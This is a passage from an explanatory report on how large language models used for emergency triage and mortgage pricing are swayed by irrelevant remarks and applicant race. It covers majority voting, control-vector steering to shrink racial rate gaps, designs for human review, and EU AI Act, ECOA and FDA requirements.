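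A majority vote over several runs reduces random variation, but it can strengthen a consistent effect. Suppose a remark lowers the chance that a model assigns level 2 from 60% to 40%. With a majority vote over five runs, the remark lowers that chance from 68% to 32%, so its effect grows from 20 to about 37 percentage points. Voting also hides how close the result was, so the system should show the nurse when the runs split 3 to 2, which suggests a boundary case.

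Aljohani and colleagues tried a different kind of vote, in which three copies of their trained model played different roles, such as one that put safety first and one that followed the guidelines strictly. Disagreement with nurses rose from 25.9% to 33.2%, and under-triage rose from 13.4% to 25.0%. This shows that combining more answers can make triage worse, though it isn't evidence against voting over identical runs.

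### Changing the model's internal activity

A lender that runs an open model on its own computers can also alter the model's internal calculations. In *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, Cook and Kazinnik (2025) tried this on five models from 2024. They gave each model 197 pairs of simulated mortgage applications that differed only in whether the applicant was Black or white, and asked for an interest rate.

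To find how a model represented race, researchers compared its internal activity for sentences that differed only in the words "Black" and "white". They combined the differences into one pattern, called a control vector. They then added or subtracted this vector at different strengths while the model processed applications, to find the strength that made the rates for Black and white applicants most similar.

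The table shows results for the more detailed applications. The gaps are in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point.

| Model | Average gap before | Average gap after | Pairs with different rates before | Pairs with different rates after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R | 23.5 | 12.8 | 64 | 53 |
| Command R+ | 17.6 | 12.0 | 75 | 55 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.5 | 6.1 | 24 | 23 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32.4 | 9.5 | 31 | 10 |
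| Mistral v0.3 | 14.0 | 3.9 | 52 | 19 |

The gaps shrank but never disappeared. In a simpler test that used the applicant's university as a clue to race, Mistral's average gap fell from 29.3 to 16.1 basis points, but the number of pairs with different rates rose from 58 to 72, which the average alone would not show.

Cook and Kazinnik seem to have chosen the strength and measured the improvement on the same applications, which would make the method look better than it is. The best strength also varied with the model and prompt. For Command R, it was −0.2 when the application stated race and +0.2 when it gave only the university, so a setting that helps with one prompt could do harm with another.

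The method is also hard to reconcile with a legal ban on treating applicants differently because of race. It changes the calculations for only one racial group, so a lender would have to know each applicant's race and process the groups differently.

Altering a model's internal activity could also remove useful information that overlaps with the race pattern. The study's tables report the gap between groups but not whether the new rates still reflect credit risk, so a lender would have to check that separately.

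Cook and Kazinnik warn that an instruction such as "use no bias" may hide a bias without removing it. They base this warning mainly on how strongly race appears in the models' internal activity, rather than on a comparison of the two remedies.

### Human review of boundary cases

Staff can't recheck every decision, so they need a way to choose which ones to review. Disagreement between repeated runs is one sign of a boundary case, but checking for it can miss errors caused by a strong distractor. In the ketoacidosis case, Claude Opus 4.6 nearly always gave the wrong advice when the message included the reassuring remark, so repeated runs with that version would usually agree on the wrong answer.

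A better check would run each record once as written and once without the opinions and social details, and have a person decide whenever the levels differ. The reviewer would still see any deleted sentence that was real evidence. This idea follows from the paired experiments, but it needs its own test, because the step that finds and deletes the sentences could also make mistakes.

In a department with 50,000 visits a year, a system that flagged 10% of patients would create about 14 reviews a day. The hospital could temporarily give a patient waiting for review the more urgent of the two levels, though this could delay other patients. The nurse should choose a level before seeing the model's answer, because that answer could influence the nurse's choice, as another person's opinion might. Nurses also make mistakes, and the same remark may sway them, so the hospital should test the combined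 decisions of nurse and model.

### What the law requires

As of December 2026, the EU AI Act and the US rules on credit and clinical decision software do not specifically require a distractor test.

The AI Act imposes extra duties on "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page lists examples, including credit scoring for consumer loans and mortgages, and systems that prioritize patients in emergency departments. The credit category covers people, not companies.

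A triage system can count as high-risk in two ways. Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), a triage system that is not a medical device falls under Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses. One that is a medical device can instead qualify under the rules for regulated products. A model that assesses symptoms to assign an ESI level would probably be a medical device, since the Commission's example of a triage system that is not one performs no clinical assessment.

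Article 15 of the EU AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate and robust, to perform consistently, and to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and inconsistencies. Their instructions must state their accuracy. A distractor test would be useful evidence of robustness, but the article doesn't require a particular test or set a maximum flip rate.

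These duties have not started yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets their start date as 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for those that qualify as regulated products. Systems already in use by the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

The same regulation lets more organizations use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias when strictly necessary. A test that adds invented labels to anonymized cases may not need such data.

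In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending. Its regulations used to include an "effects test", under which a neutral policy could be unlawful if it harmed one group more than another without sufficient justification. The CFPB's final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), took effect on 21 July 2026. KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules Regulation B Section 1071 and Disparate Impact Liability* explains that the rule removes the effects test but keeps the ban on disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a protected trait.

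Submitting the same application with only the race changed is therefore still directly relevant to federal law. Changing only the spelling or neighbourhood may matter more under state law. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* names California, Massachusetts and New Jersey as states that still have strict anti-discrimination rules.

US lenders must also give the specific main reasons for refusing credit, or tell applicants that they can ask for them. The 2026 rule changed other parts of the regulation but not this requirement. A lender shouldn't copy the model's explanation when giving these reasons, because models' explanations sometimes leave out what changed the decision. If ordinary code assigns the tier, the lender can identify exactly which condition the applicant failed to meet.

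The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) guidance interprets a 2016 US law that exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that health professionals can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the FDA thinks software for time-critical decisions may not meet this condition, but does not define "time-critical".

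The FDA also plans not to enforce device rules for some software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate. But Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains that this policy does not cover software that predicts the risk of a time-critical event, so a tool that gives emergency patients a single ESI level would probably remain under FDA oversight. The guidance covers only software for health professionals, so it doesn't settle how the FDA would treat a consumer service such as ChatGPT Health.
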